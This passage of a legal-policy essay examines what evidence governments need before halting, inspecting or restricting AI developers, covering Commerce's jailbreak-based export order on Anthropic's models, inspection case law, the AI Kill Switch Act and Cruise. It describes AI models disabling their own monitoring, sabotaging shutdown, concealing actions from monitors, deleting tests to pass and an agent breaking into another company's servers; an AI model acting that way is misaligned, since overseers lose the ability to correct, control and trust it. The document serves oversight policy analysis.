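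### What Commerce had to find

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce that runs export controls, normally publishes its rules, but it can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately and immediately imposes a licence requirement on a particular export. The bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), no earlier letter had been as broad as this one.

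One of the two legal grounds Lutnick cited was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The same section of the Act provides for several government departments to identify such technologies together. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. He was explaining how is-informed letters work, so it is unclear how Commerce had satisfied the provision on emerging technologies.

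The other ground was a regulation, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. It allows the bureau to require a licence where there is "an unacceptable risk" that military intelligence in China, Russia or certain other countries will obtain or use the item. The regulation sets no standard of proof for that finding and no threshold for the risk itself, so an official can set a new threshold for every company.

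After the letter arrives, the developer can apply for a licence, but the bureau reviews applications under this rule with a "presumption of denial".

The same bureau has a clearer test for its Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that generally may not receive US exports. To add a company, officials need "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that it is involved in activities against US interests or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The requirement for specific facts resembles reasonable suspicion. The bureau had no written standard for the order that took an American company's main product off the market.

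### What a court could check

Congress has ruled out the usual substantial-evidence review for orders like this one. The U.S. Code section *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts almost everything officials do under the Export Control Reform Act from the ordinary rules on public notice, hearings and judicial review.

A company can still challenge Commerce in court, but only on narrow grounds, as the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022). Changji ran a spinning mill in Xinjiang, and Commerce had put it on the Entity List for using forced labour, which the company denied. The judges held that they could intervene only if the agency had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a "clear and mandatory" prohibition in the statute. They called such a claim "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and said that courts owe the executive extra deference on national security. Because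 an ordinary factual mistake is not enough, a developer who could show that Commerce had misjudged a jailbreak would probably still lose, unless it also had a constitutional claim, which the judges did not consider in Changji's appeal.

Legion's lawyers have a stronger argument about the law than about the evidence. They deny that using a model over the internet is an export. Mayer Brown cites three published opinions in which the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules. It also cites a bill in Congress to extend the rules to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if they already applied. A Fable 5 user never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the bureau has not treated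 a potential release of technology as an actual one.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) nevertheless considers the legal framework plausible on its face. Even if Legion won, a ruling that access is not an export would not establish how sure officials must be when they do have the power to act. A judge may also decide that there is nothing left to rule on, because Commerce has lifted the order.

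### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. He gave no facts to support this concern and did not explain what those users could do with the models.

Rozenshtein reports a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, which enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model, the company refused, and the administration reluctantly used export controls as a last resort.

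Kessler defended the decision at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". When a member asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that assesses frontier models. He described no test result. In a post on X announcing the end of the controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). That is too vague for another developer to know what would satisfy him.

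On the evening of the order, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company said it had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor vulnerabilities, all of them already known. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that opens up a wide range of dangerous abilities at once.

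Both sides accept that the jailbreak existed, but they disagree about how much it could do and whether Anthropic had a fair chance to respond. The source who spoke to Fortune about the 90 minutes also said that the company had not been told earlier of a national security threat. Sacks called the company's response a refusal, but he and the source could be describing the same few hours of phone calls.

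Anthropic's first statement also omitted that, in one case, Fable 5 had found a vulnerability and also written code showing how to exploit it. The company disclosed this in its post of 30 June, and said that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. It added that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as inadequate. But this is Anthropic's account, published on the day a long negotiation ended, and CAISI's testers may have reached that view only after 12 June.

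Politics makes the government's motive harder to judge. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order. DW reports that officials also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners, so they were not concerned only about Anthropic, but this was a request rather than an order. Kaplow argues for a high standard of proof where officials may be punishing an opponent. That argument applies to a case like this whether or not officials were punishing Anthropic, because outsiders cannot find out.

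### What each standard would have required on 12 June

Whether Commerce had enough evidence depends on what it had to prove. That could have been any of three things: that the technique got past Fable 5's safeguards, that the technique gave attackers something they could not get elsewhere, or that there was a serious risk of foreign military intelligence using the models. Only the last resembles the test in the regulation. The table gives a judgment on each, based on what is now public about what people knew on 12 June.

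| Standard | The jailbreak worked | It gave attackers something new | Serious risk of military-intelligence use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Met | Probably met | Probably met |
| Reasonable grounds to believe | Met | Unclear | Unclear |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Met | Not met | Too little public evidence |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Probably met | Not met | Too little public evidence |

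The first column is easy to settle, because Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration and did not deny that the technique worked. On that basis, an official could reasonably have demanded Amazon's report and Anthropic's logs, and sent in testers.

The second column matters most for a halt. Amazon was an expert source with a working demonstration, and as an investor in Anthropic it had some reason not to exaggerate. The model was also unusually dangerous without its safeguards. These facts should be enough for reasonable suspicion. Reasonable grounds would depend on whether anyone in government had tried the same requests on other models. If the requests had worked only on Fable 5, that standard would be met. If nobody had checked, officials could not tell a dangerous jailbreak from routine bug-fixing.

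Under a preponderance standard, the public can weigh Sacks's phrase about a cyber weapon against Anthropic's claim to have reproduced the result. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the answer and did not publish its detailed comparison until 30 June. An official deciding on 12 June would have had two unsupported claims, so whoever bore the burden of proof would have lost. The clear and convincing standard would have required something like independent tests in which the technique worked against many kinds of target while widely available models failed.

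The public record is incomplete for the third column. Anthropic prohibits access from within China, and a spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its conversations with the company. Mayer Brown, by contrast, thinks the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding some factual basis. Intelligence agencies might also have known of an actual attempt to use the models and had good reason to keep it secret. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick for the factual basis and the "evidentiary thresholds" and offered to hear the answer in a classified session. Without that answer, nobody outside government can tell whether the evidence was strong or almost non-existent.

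Even strong evidence about China would not fully explain the order's breadth. The order left Americans free to use both models, and a Chinese agent could pose as an American. This weakens the best defence of the order's breadth, which is that such an agent could pose as a customer from any country. Anthropic shut Americans out only because it could not tell them apart from its other users.

### Anthropic's call for a statutory process

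In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had already argued in an essay that month that the government should have power to block a frontier model found, "in light of third-party assessment, to present unacceptable risks". He also wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

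An outside assessment would have given officials better evidence than a demonstration relayed by phone. But Amodei's phrase "unacceptable risks" is almost the same as the one in the export regulation, and neither specifies how large the risk must be or how sure the official must be of it. A statute using his wording would still need to specify both.

Maldonado proposes a more detailed procedure. The government would send the developer confidential written notice of a jailbreak and set a fixed period to repair the safeguards. Officials would escalate only if the repair failed, starting with milder steps such as tiered access, and the developer could appeal. She would allow an immediate shutdown for a credible risk of catastrophe. Her procedure might not have spared Anthropic, because by Sacks's account the company had refused a repair and escalation was justified. But it would have left a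 dated written record of what officials asked for and how Anthropic answered, making the dispute over those facts much easier to settle.

### Should officials first show that the danger is new?

Maldonado also proposes that before officials restrict an American model whose weights are private, they should prove that the capability at issue is not already available in foreign models or in open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Otherwise, she argues, the restriction does not improve security and pushes users towards models that no US authority can patch or monitor.

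The decision formula partly supports her. Suppose again that a needless halt causes a loss of 100 and a needed one averts a loss of 900, so a halt is worthwhile if the probability that it is needed exceeds 10 per cent. If attackers could do nine-tenths of the same damage with another model, the halt averts only 90, and the threshold rises to $100/(100+90)$, or about 53 per cent. When substitutes are available, a halt that suspicion alone would otherwise justify can therefore require a preponderance of the evidence.

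Most of Anthropic's comparisons would not count under Maldonado's wording, because GPT-5.5 and the older Claude models are American systems with private weights, which the government could also restrict. The relevant comparison is Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that Anthropic says found the same vulnerabilities and reproduced the exploit. If independent testers confirmed that result, the government would fail her test for everything in Amazon's report.

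It might still pass if it described the capability differently. Anthropic compared models on the flaws in the report, while officials may have feared what else the technique could unlock. Other models could find those known flaws, but by Anthropic's own account, none could find unknown flaws as well as Mythos 5. The company says the jailbreak did not expose that ability, but rerunning Amazon's examples on weaker models shows only that those examples were easy. To test the claim, testers would have to try the technique on harder targets.

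An absolute requirement would also be too strict. Officials would have to prove that no foreign or open-weight model could do the same job, and a rival that does it slowly and unreliably is a poor substitute for one that does it in seconds. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks is better because it measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. It separately rates how many tasks the jailbreak works for, how much skill it needs and how easily others could discover it. Officials could make the comparison with existing tools quickly for a specific report, since Anthropic claimed to have done so by the evening of 12 June, and they should normally have the result before ordering a halt.

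The test makes sense only for dangers that come from users. If a model disables the monitoring on its own servers, as the engineer alleged in the opening example, the existence of a foreign model with the same fault doesn't make it safer to leave the first one running.

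## What must a government show before it inspects an AI developer?

An inspection could have settled much of the dispute over Anthropic's jailbreak. The US Constitution allows inspections on far weaker evidence than most people would want for a halt, if a statute authorizes them. How much officials must show depends mainly on why they chose the company. A routine inspection follows a plan that treats similar companies alike, so officials don't need to suspect anyone. An inspection for cause singles out one company for something it may have done, so officials need specific facts to justify it.

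### Two ways to get a warrant

The distinction goes back to *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967). On a routine annual visit, a San Francisco housing inspector learned that a man was living at the back of the ground floor he leased, apparently against the building's permit. The man repeatedly refused to let inspectors in without a warrant, and the city prosecuted him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he could insist on a warrant, but it also made such warrants easy to get. Inspectors could rely on reasonable standards for the whole area, such as the building type or the time since the last visit, without having to believe that his home in particular broke the housing code.

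The Court reasoned that nobody can see faulty wiring from the street, and that even the occupant may not know about it. Similarly, outsiders can't see a flaw in an AI model, and the developer may have missed it.

On the same day, in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967), the Court extended the warrant requirement to business premises. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied both rulings to workplace safety inspections. An inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had visited an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, which had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner, Bill Barlow, refused to let the inspector past the customer area, and the Court agreed that the agency needed a warrant or its equivalent.

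OSHA could get a warrant by offering "specific evidence of an existing violation" or by showing that it had picked the firm under a general plan with neutral criteria. A federal court in Louisiana later accepted a plan aimed at types of manufacturer with high rates of injuries that made workers miss days of work, according to a Justice Department brief.

Justice Stevens dissented in *Barlow's*, objecting that the majority had invented a warrant that did not need probable cause, though the Constitution requires it for every warrant. He would have allowed reasonable routine inspections without a warrant. The majority saw a use even for a warrant that was easy to get, because it keeps inspectors from choosing targets on their own and lets the owner know how far the search may go.

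A neutral plan is harder to write for AI than for workplaces. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a criterion that sounds general, such as "developers that restrict military use of their models", may fit just one of them. The safest plan is to inspect every frontier developer at the same interval, with extra visits tied to events such as the start of a very large training run. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a legislative blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), also relies mainly on scheduled examinations, and adds for-cause examinations in response to incident reports and whistleblowers.

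The Court did not say how much specific evidence an inspection for cause needs, only that probable cause "in the criminal law sense" is unnecessary. The workplace safety statute does set a standard for employee complaints. If an employee complains in writing and the agency finds "reasonable grounds to believe" that a violation or danger exists, the agency must make a special inspection as soon as practicable. That standard is higher than reasonable suspicion. An AI statute could use both standards, allowing officials to inspect on reasonable suspicion and requiring them to inspect on reasonable grounds. The requirement would keep a regulator that was too close to the industry from ignoring a well-supported complaint.

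### Demands for records

Officials need even less to demand documents. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Federal Trade Commission's demand for reports on how salt producers were complying with its order to stop certain trade practices. Under the *Morton Salt* test, a judge should enforce a demand for corporate records if the agency has authority to make it, the demand is not too indefinite and the information is reasonably relevant. Justice Jackson wrote that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion of a violation, or just to assure itself that there isn't one. Four years earlier, in a case about newspaper publishers' wage records, the Court had similarly treated vagueness and excessive breadth as the main constitutional objections to an authorised, relevant demand.

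A developer still has a right to object before it is punished for refusing an inspection. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), a city ordinance let police read hotel guest registers on demand and arrest any operator who refused. The Court struck down that power by five votes to four because hotels had no chance to take their objections to a neutral decision-maker first. The majority worried that police could otherwise search a hotel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still arrest the owner for refusing another search.

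The remedy was modest, because an officer can write out a subpoena, which is a formal demand for records, without probable cause, and a judge needs to review it only if the hotel objects. The majority noted that a 2002 Justice Department report had counted about 335 federal powers to issue subpoenas of this kind. If an officer reasonably suspects that someone will tamper with the register before the hearing, he can guard it until then. Justice Scalia, dissenting, was baffled that anyone would think seizing a register less intrusive than reading it. His objection is weaker for an AI developer's logs, because the company can make a sealed copy, keep working with the original and argue about access afterwards.

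The US government has already demanded records from AI developers without suspecting any of them of wrongdoing. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, trace the demand to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the Act to make developers report on training, security and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Act was due to expire that September unless Congress extended it, so a dedicated statute would be a firmer basis for such demands.

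### Would frontier AI count as closely regulated?

US officials can inspect some businesses without a warrant or suspicion of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court allows this in "closely regulated" industries, reasoning that people who enter them expect inspections. By the time of *Patel*, the Court had recognized only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards.

The junkyard case, *New York v. Burger* (1987), gives the fullest account of the test. New York junkyard owners needed a licence, had to record every vehicle and part in a "police book", and faced criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Other states had similar laws. The inspection provision dated back only to 1979, but the Court treated junkyards as a new branch of the second-hand trade, which the city had regulated for at least 140 years.

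Frontier AI would probably not qualify today, because it has no comparable regulated predecessor and the existing rules are limited. ARI counts three states that have passed laws requiring developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a company tests for and manages severe risks. A duty to publish such a framework does not give a company notice that inspectors will visit periodically.

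The AI industry's newness would not by itself rule out warrantless inspections, however. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), a case about stone quarries, the Court said it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never be inspected without a warrant merely because their regulation was recent.

The justices disagreed about whether danger matters. The majority in *Patel* distinguished hotels from the four industries partly because hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous". An AI developer could say the same of a model that does harm only when a criminal misuses it, but hardly of one that disables its own monitoring. Scalia thought danger was irrelevant because the test depends on what people in the trade expect. He noted that lower courts had applied the exception to barbershops, nursing homes and rabbit dealers. In *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally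 required*, an analysis published on the day of the decision, Little reads *Patel* as apparently narrowing the exception. If so, some of those rulings may no longer stand.

Congress could strengthen the case by regulating frontier AI thoroughly, but one clause authorising inspections would not be enough. The majority in *Patel* remarked that Los Angeles had "wisely" not argued that the ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. A statute would also need to impose other duties, such as registration, record-keeping and security, so that no developer could be surprised by an inspection.

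A law allowing warrantless inspections of AI developers would then have to meet three further conditions from *Burger*. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, which would be easy to show for AI. Inspections without a warrant must be necessary to the scheme. And the statute must substitute for a warrant by giving companies notice of what to expect and limiting inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope. For AI, that would mean specifying which developers are covered, how often inspectors come, which systems and records they may examine, what they may copy and who may see it. The mining law that the Court upheld in *Dewey* required at least four inspections a year of underground mines. The Los Angeles ordinance failed partly because it set no schedule.

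The second condition would be the hardest to meet. Officials can argue that a developer could delete its logs while they waited for a judge. The Court accepted a similar argument for mines but rejected it for hotels, because police could get a warrant without telling the hotel. AI inspectors could also get a warrant without telling the developer. So it would be a mistake to build a statute around this exception when ordinary administrative warrants would give officials nearly everything they need. State legislators have another reason for caution, since New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's constitution in 1992.

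In an emergency, officials may be able to inspect a company in any industry without a warrant. *Camara* preserved the prompt inspections that courts had traditionally allowed, citing cases on rotten food and contagious disease. A model copying itself to outside servers would probably qualify as an emergency, but an engineer's account of an incident last month probably would not, unless the incident was likely to happen again soon.

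### Should officials need any suspicion at all?

The Constitution sets only a minimum standard, and Congress could set a higher one. The usual argument for requiring reasonable suspicion is that officials would otherwise search a company they dislike until they found some violation. Inspectors would also see training methods that rivals would pay for, and an inspector may later work for one of those rivals.

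Giving inspectors access to model weights is a more serious worry. Anyone who steals the weights has the model. Every inspector with access is another person a foreign intelligence service can bribe or hack, so a badly designed inspection could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

The decision formula shows how much the risk of a leak can raise the threshold for inspection. Suppose an inspection costs 1 unit in staff time and disruption, and averts a loss of 20 if the company is hiding a dangerous fault. It is worthwhile once the probability of a fault passes 5 per cent. If each visit also carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the model's weights, and a leak would cost 4,000, the expected cost of a visit rises from 1 to 5 and the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Most of that extra cost disappears if inspectors run their tests on the developer's own machines and never handle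 the weights. Good security therefore lets a regulator inspect on weaker evidence, as well as protecting the developer.

Even 25 per cent is below the average figure for reasonable suspicion in either survey of judges, so the costs of an ordinary visit do not justify requiring suspicion, at least on these numbers. The risk of abuse is a better reason to require it, and that risk depends more on who chooses the target than on the cost of any one visit.

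The argument for letting officials inspect without suspicion is that the company holds most of the evidence. If officials needed evidence before they could inspect, they would learn about problems only from leaks and from incidents too large to hide. A developer that kept poor records and made its staff afraid to speak up would then be the least likely to face an inspection.

Scheduled inspections answer this argument without letting officials choose targets freely. They also protect whistleblowers. If inspectors come only after a tip, the company knows that somebody talked and may be able to guess who. If they come every few months anyway, they can examine the engineer's servers along with several others, and the company learns much less about whether anyone talked. But an official who uses a tip to bring a visit forward is inspecting for cause and should have to meet the standard for such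 inspections. Otherwise, officials could pick targets while claiming to follow a neutral plan.

Reasonable suspicion is about the right standard for these extra visits. It requires the official to write down specific facts about one company, so a judge can check them later. One credible employee can supply those facts. A preponderance standard would require officials to establish most of the case before they could look for the evidence.

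### Treaties that use votes instead

International inspectors face the same problem, except that no judge can issue a warrant against a state. Two arms-control treaties rely on votes.

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection but must supply the information behind its concern. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. They may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. The inspection therefore proceeds if at least 11 members decline to vote against it.

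Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has not entered into force, a request for an inspection must rest on data from the treaty's monitoring stations or a state's own technical means. The inspection goes ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 Executive Council members approve it within 96 hours, so 22 members can prevent it by voting no or abstaining.

These rules partly function as a burden of proof. If the evidence leaves most members undecided and they abstain, the chemical inspection goes ahead but the nuclear one does not. The chemical weapons rule also contains something like a standard of proof, lower than reasonable suspicion, because an inspection should go ahead unless the request is plainly frivolous.

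A vote is still a poor measure of proof, because it counts the members who are convinced without measuring how convinced each of them is. Suppose all 51 members of the nuclear council think there is a 40 per cent chance that a secret test took place. The request gets no votes if each member wants to be more than half sure, but it may get all 51 if each would act on reasonable suspicion. The treaty does not specify which standard members should use. Members may also vote with their allies regardless of the data. Negotiators accept this partly because governments want to use secret intelligence without proving it in public, and a vote lets them act without agreeing on reasons.

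The choice of default would matter a great deal in a treaty that stopped AI development worldwide, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes. Inspectors would be looking for secret training runs, and a cheating state would gain from every abstention under the nuclear rule. The chemical weapons rule seems the better starting point, especially since the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the inspected state shield sensitive material unrelated to the accusation. An AI treaty could protect model weights in the same way. But states may not use a right to inspect even when it is easy to invoke. No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because an accuser that found nothing would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return. AI negotiators would do well to add routine inspections that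 nobody has to request, as the convention does for declared facilities.

### A whistleblower reports an unreported incident

Suppose the law requires developers to report any attempt by a model to disable its monitoring. The engineer from the opening example gives the official two dates, the server names and the commands he saw. The company has reported nothing and says he misread a routine test.

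The official can start with a demand for records, which requires no suspicion under *Morton Salt*. She should ask for the logs of those servers around the two dates, any internal messages about the commands, and the plan for the supposed test. A demand for "all documents concerning safety" would invite an objection that it is too broad. She should also order the company to preserve the logs at once, since it may challenge the demand in court before handing anything over.

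The test plan is the most useful item. Say that she puts the chance of a real incident at 40 per cent after hearing both sides. If the company was running a routine test, there is a 90 per cent chance that it can produce a plan written beforehand. If the incident was real, there is only a 10 per cent chance, perhaps because of a forgery or an unrelated test on the same day. When no plan appears, the probability of a real incident rises to

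$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.9}{0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 86\%.$$

When a plan does appear, the probability falls to about 7 per cent. The figures are invented, but a simple request can clearly change an official's estimate a lot in either direction. She should also ask for the file's edit history, because a plan is easy to write after the fact.

If the company produces a convincing plan, she has no good reason for a special visit and can wait to check the servers at the next scheduled inspection. If it produces nothing, or the logs have a gap on one of the dates, she has reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke the reporting rule. Under a statute modelled on the workplace safety law, she would then have to inspect.

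The Court in *Barlow's* said that the government may use what employees report, but that their reports do not justify entry without a warrant. If the company refuses entry, the inspector can ask a judge for a warrant, citing the engineer's statement and the missing records. She can apply without telling the company if she fears that someone will delete files. The warrant should cover the named servers, the monitoring software and the staff who ran it. It need not cover the model's weights, because inspectors can learn from the logs whether the commands ran.

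She may also want to inspect before the company answers, if she suspects that it is already altering the logs. The engineer's report should give her reasonable suspicion, which is why that standard suits the power to inspect better than a stricter one. Her evidence so far concerns only a missing report and two past events. She does not yet know whether the model could do the same thing again, or whether it would matter if it did.

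## What must it show before it slows or restricts an AI system?

The official now has the engineer's account, and the company can't produce a plan for the supposed test. Inspectors may need weeks to find out why the model sent those commands, and the model is still running. In the meantime, she may want to make it less dangerous without switching it off. Unlike an inspection, this would affect customers, but most could carry on working.

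### Ways to restrict a model

The operator of a model can slow its answers, cap how many requests each customer sends, or give it fewer chips to run on. These limits suit dangers that grow with the amount of use, such as mass-produced fraudulent emails. Suspending an account affects only one customer and requires evidence about only that customer, but it would not stop a model that disables its own monitoring regardless of who is using it. In that case, the operator can disable one of the model's functions, such as internet access or permission to change settings on the servers it runs on.

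Limiting access to vetted users keeps the whole model running for a few trusted customers, but everyone else loses it. Mythos 5, for example, returned to roughly 100 US institutions this way. The operator can also go back to an earlier version, which keeps the service going if that version doesn't have the same fault and customers' software still works with it.

An official needs evidence of how the harm would happen, as well as how likely it is, because the wrong restriction may achieve nothing. If a model has already planted software on another company's network, for example, slowing the model does not remove that software. TJ Marlin, who runs the AI security company Guardrail Technologies, says in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that a kill switch has to reach "what the agent can do and touch".

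### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would let the secretary of homeland security order such restrictions. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. In late November the bill, H.R. 9917, was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu's office published a copy dated 13 July, which may differ slightly from the introduced version.

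The bill covers companies that offer others an AI system whose training used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices, if they earned at least $500 million from that system in the previous year. The secretary would have to write rules requiring these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident.

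While writing the rules, the secretary must consider a graduated framework for responding to "evidence of a credible risk" before an incident happens. Its steps include throttling the system, disabling a capability, returning to an earlier version and shutting the system down, depending on how severe and immediate the risk is. This standard resembles reasonable suspicion, but the secretary may reject the framework after considering it. The clause also concerns what companies must be technically able to do, and it does not clearly let the secretary order them to do it. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* therefore overstates the bill's effect when it describes a graduated framework for the government's response.

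A separate clause lets the secretary issue orders. The secretary must first consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, then determine that a "covered incident has occurred". The orders can require any action "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident", from suspending one account to shutting down the model. The same finding is therefore enough for both the mildest and the harshest measure, and the bill doesn't specify how sure of it the secretary must be. By contrast, the rival FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict or suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

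A covered incident is any of the following, if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing":

1. The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
3. The model conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
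4. The model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario. Examples include subverting a monitoring mechanism, changing safety restrictions without permission and getting unauthorised access to its own weights.

These vary widely in seriousness. The second requires deaths or huge losses, while the fourth requires no harm at all. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to fix a bug, and the model instead deletes the test that detects it. The literal definition covers this because the model pursued a goal that nobody intended. A shutdown order would be absurd, but only the word "proportionate" rules it out. The third would also require officials to prove what software intended or concealed, which may be very hard.

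Testers might find that another model disables its monitoring in 300 of 1,000 laboratory runs. This is far more alarming than a deleted test, but the secretary could not order the company to slow the model down, because nothing has happened outside testing.

The exception for testing would also decide the engineer's case. The secretary could probably use every measure in the bill if the model tried to disable its monitoring during ordinary work, but could use none if, as the company says, it was a routine test. Because so much depends on this disputed fact, the bill should specify how convinced the secretary must be.

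The bill might not even cover the incident that preceded it. Two days before Lieu and Moran introduced it, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside an evaluation and involved an unreleased model, so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was structured testing. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place "in a controlled environment", which does not describe another company's servers. The government's reading seems better, but the bill does not define "other structured testing".

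### Appeals under the bill

A company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider an order, which stays in force in the meantime. The secretary then has five days to reply, and if no reply comes, the request is treated as refused. The company could therefore be without its model for a week and never learn why, because the House bill requires the secretary to report the determination to Congress but not to explain it to the company.

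The company can also ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to review the order within 60 days. The bill sets no standard of review. The judges would probably use the general test for informal agency decisions and ask whether the order was "arbitrary" or "capricious". That would be difficult to judge if the secretary had never written down reasons. The order has no end date.

The bill gives companies more protection against fines than against shutdowns. The secretary can fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules, or $20 million a day for defying an order, but only after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The secretary can issue the original order without either. Urgency can justify skipping these steps for the first few days of a shutdown, but not for a rate limit that lasts a year.

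Marlin also complains that nobody has defined who decides, or what happens when a false alarm shuts down a critical system. The bill settles who decides but hardly addresses false alarms. The secretary must consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but not when issuing an order, which only has to be proportionate to the incident.

### What California knew when it restricted Cruise

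California's Department of Motor Vehicles has had to choose between restricting a fleet of driverless cars and stopping it. On the night of 17 August 2023, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, entered a San Francisco intersection on a green light. An emergency vehicle answering a call hit it, KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco* reports. The collision injured the robotaxi's passenger, and another Cruise car crashed the same night.

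The next day, the department asked Cruise to halve its fleet. The department was still trying "to determine the facts", according to a statement quoted in Fox Business's *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet*. Cruise agreed to run no more than 50 cars by day and 150 by night.

*San Francisco orders Cruise cut robotaxi fleet after collision firetruck* (Hull, 2023) calls the cut to Cruise's fleet an order, but the department described it as a request. An official who only makes a request doesn't have to meet any standard of proof. But Carscoops reports that the department had reserved the right to suspend Cruise's permits if it found "an unreasonable risk to public safety", so Cruise was not entirely free to refuse. When it made the request, the department knew of two crashes and had not established who was at fault, which roughly amounts to reasonable suspicion.

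On 2 October, another driver hit a pedestrian, who fell into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the pedestrian still underneath, travelling about 20 feet at up to 7 miles per hour. In its suspension order, California DMV (2023) wrote that Cruise met its officials on 3 October and showed them a video that ended at the first stop, without mentioning that the car had moved again. The officials learned of the second movement from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October they suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver.

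By then the department knew what this car had done, but it was much less sure about the rest of the fleet. It wrote that Cruise's vehicles "may lack the ability" to respond safely when a pedestrian is involved, and that they posed an unreasonable risk until it could decide whether they were safe. One accident is better evidence about a robotaxi fleet than about a city's human drivers, because cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistakes, as do copies of an AI model. Still, the circumstances were unusual, and the department did not claim to know how often the fault would recur.

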